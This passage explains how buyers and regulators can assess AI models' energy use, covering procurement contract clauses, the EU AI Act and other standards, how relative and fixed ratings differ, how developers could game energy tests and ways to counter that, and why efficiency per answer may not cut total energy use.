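The AI Energy Score documentation includes a set of contract clauses and a sample tender question that companies can use to ask each supplier for the score, or an equivalent rating, of every model it proposes. A supplier without either can instead give estimated energy use for "typical workloads", carbon figures, efficiency techniques and any outside certification.

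The clauses require the supplier to:

- disclose a score or detailed energy figures for every model it delivers;
- make commercially reasonable efforts to improve efficiency without reducing performance;
- provide updated scores on request, and notify the buyer of material changes;
- accept that missing disclosures, or a material deviation from the disclosed score, may be a breach of contract.

These clauses are a useful start, mainly because they get suppliers to measure. They are a weak way to choose between suppliers because they don't specify the server settings or a minimum accuracy, and they let each supplier choose its own typical workload. Two suppliers could answer honestly and still differ by a factor of 100, for the same reasons that the gpt-oss-120b figures differed.

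The penalty clause could also penalize a supplier that has changed nothing, because a model's stars can fall when better models arrive. A contract should therefore refer to watt-hours instead of stars. It should also allow a margin for measurement error, since a supplier that runs the test once could miss a 10% limit by chance.

A stronger clause would use the buyer's own test. It could require that the named configuration use no more than 2 Wh per completed task on a fixed set of 500 tasks, complete at least 85% of them, and stay within 15% of the energy limit over five runs. The supplier would repeat the test after any change to the model, number format or server software. If the supplier hosts the service, the buyer can also ask for monthly totals for requests and energy use.

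### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document each model's energy consumption. If they don't know it, they can estimate it from the computing resources used. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers in August 2026. Open models are mostly exempt from this requirement unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

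Developers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it, so buyers won't get a ranking from it. The information developers must give to companies building on their models doesn't include energy use.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds a form for this documentation. Providers use it to report training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report the amount of computation on a stated task, because energy depends on more than the model. Operation counts are a poor guide to measured energy, so even a regulator with all the forms couldn't reliably rank the models. However, the Act allows the Commission to set a common measurement method through further rules.

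ISO/IEC 21031, an international standard from 2024, defines a rate of carbon emissions per unit of work for software but lets the user choose the unit. Two companies could both comply with the standard while one reports emissions per token and the other per completed task.

In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, introduced in the Senate in February 2024, would have started work on measurement standards and a voluntary reporting system. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

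### Relative stars, fixed limits and tuning to the test

A law or contract that sets a minimum rating has to define the rating. Relative star ratings, like those of the AI Energy Score, compare a model with the others in the test. Nobody has to decide in advance how much energy use is reasonable, and the standard rises as models improve. But relative ratings are a poor basis for a penalty or a ban because they depend on the other models in the test.

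Fixed limits, such as five stars for anything below 10 Wh per 1,000 queries, stay the same until someone revises them, so a developer can design for them and a buyer can check them years later. But they go out of date. The EU had to rescale its appliance labels in 2021 because so many products had reached the top classes. AI models would probably need a separate limit for each task and minimum accuracy, and those limits would need revising much more often. For contracts that last a year or two, fixed limits are still the better choice.

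Either kind of rating gives developers a reason to tune their models to the test, which can lower the score without lowering energy use in practice. A developer could:

- submit a smaller or more compressed version than the one customers use;
- train the model to give very short answers to prompts like those in the test;
- reuse stored work if the test repeats the same prompts;
- submit a very inefficient model in the same class, which would stretch the scale and lift the stars of its other models.

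There is no evidence that anyone has done these things to an energy ranking, and the ratings may not yet matter enough to make it worthwhile. But the last method would work, as the calculation of Phi-4's pooled rating showed.

Measuring accuracy on the same answers makes the first two methods less attractive, because a weaker model or an answer that is too short should lose points. Yang and Armour clear the stored prompts between benchmark runs so that one run doesn't help the next. Using prompts the developer hasn't seen also helps. Checking a sample of real requests after the purchase is the strongest protection, since the supplier then has to be efficient on the actual work.

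### Energy per answer and total energy

A ranking compares energy per answer, but electricity bills and emissions depend on the total:

total energy = energy per answer × number of answers

If a company switches to a model that uses half as much energy per answer and its staff then ask three times as many questions, its total energy use rises by 50%. If staff instead ask the same number of questions but the company uses the saving to justify switching on reasoning, which multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average in Yang and Armour's tests, it uses 1.85 times as much energy as before.

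Energy use per prompt can fall while total energy use rises. Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, but Yang and Armour cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will more than double between 2024 and 2030, from about 415 TWh. AI is a major reason for the expected growth. This doesn't prove that efficiency causes the growth, since demand for AI might have risen anyway, but lower costs per answer make new uses affordable, such as agents that run for hours.

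Choosing an efficient model is most likely to reduce total energy use when the number of requests doesn't depend on the model's efficiency. For example, a company that has to classify two million old documents once will save energy by using the more efficient model. With a public chatbot, total energy use may not fall because the number of requests could grow, so the company running it should set a yearly limit in kilowatt-hours and track both the number of requests and the energy each one takes.
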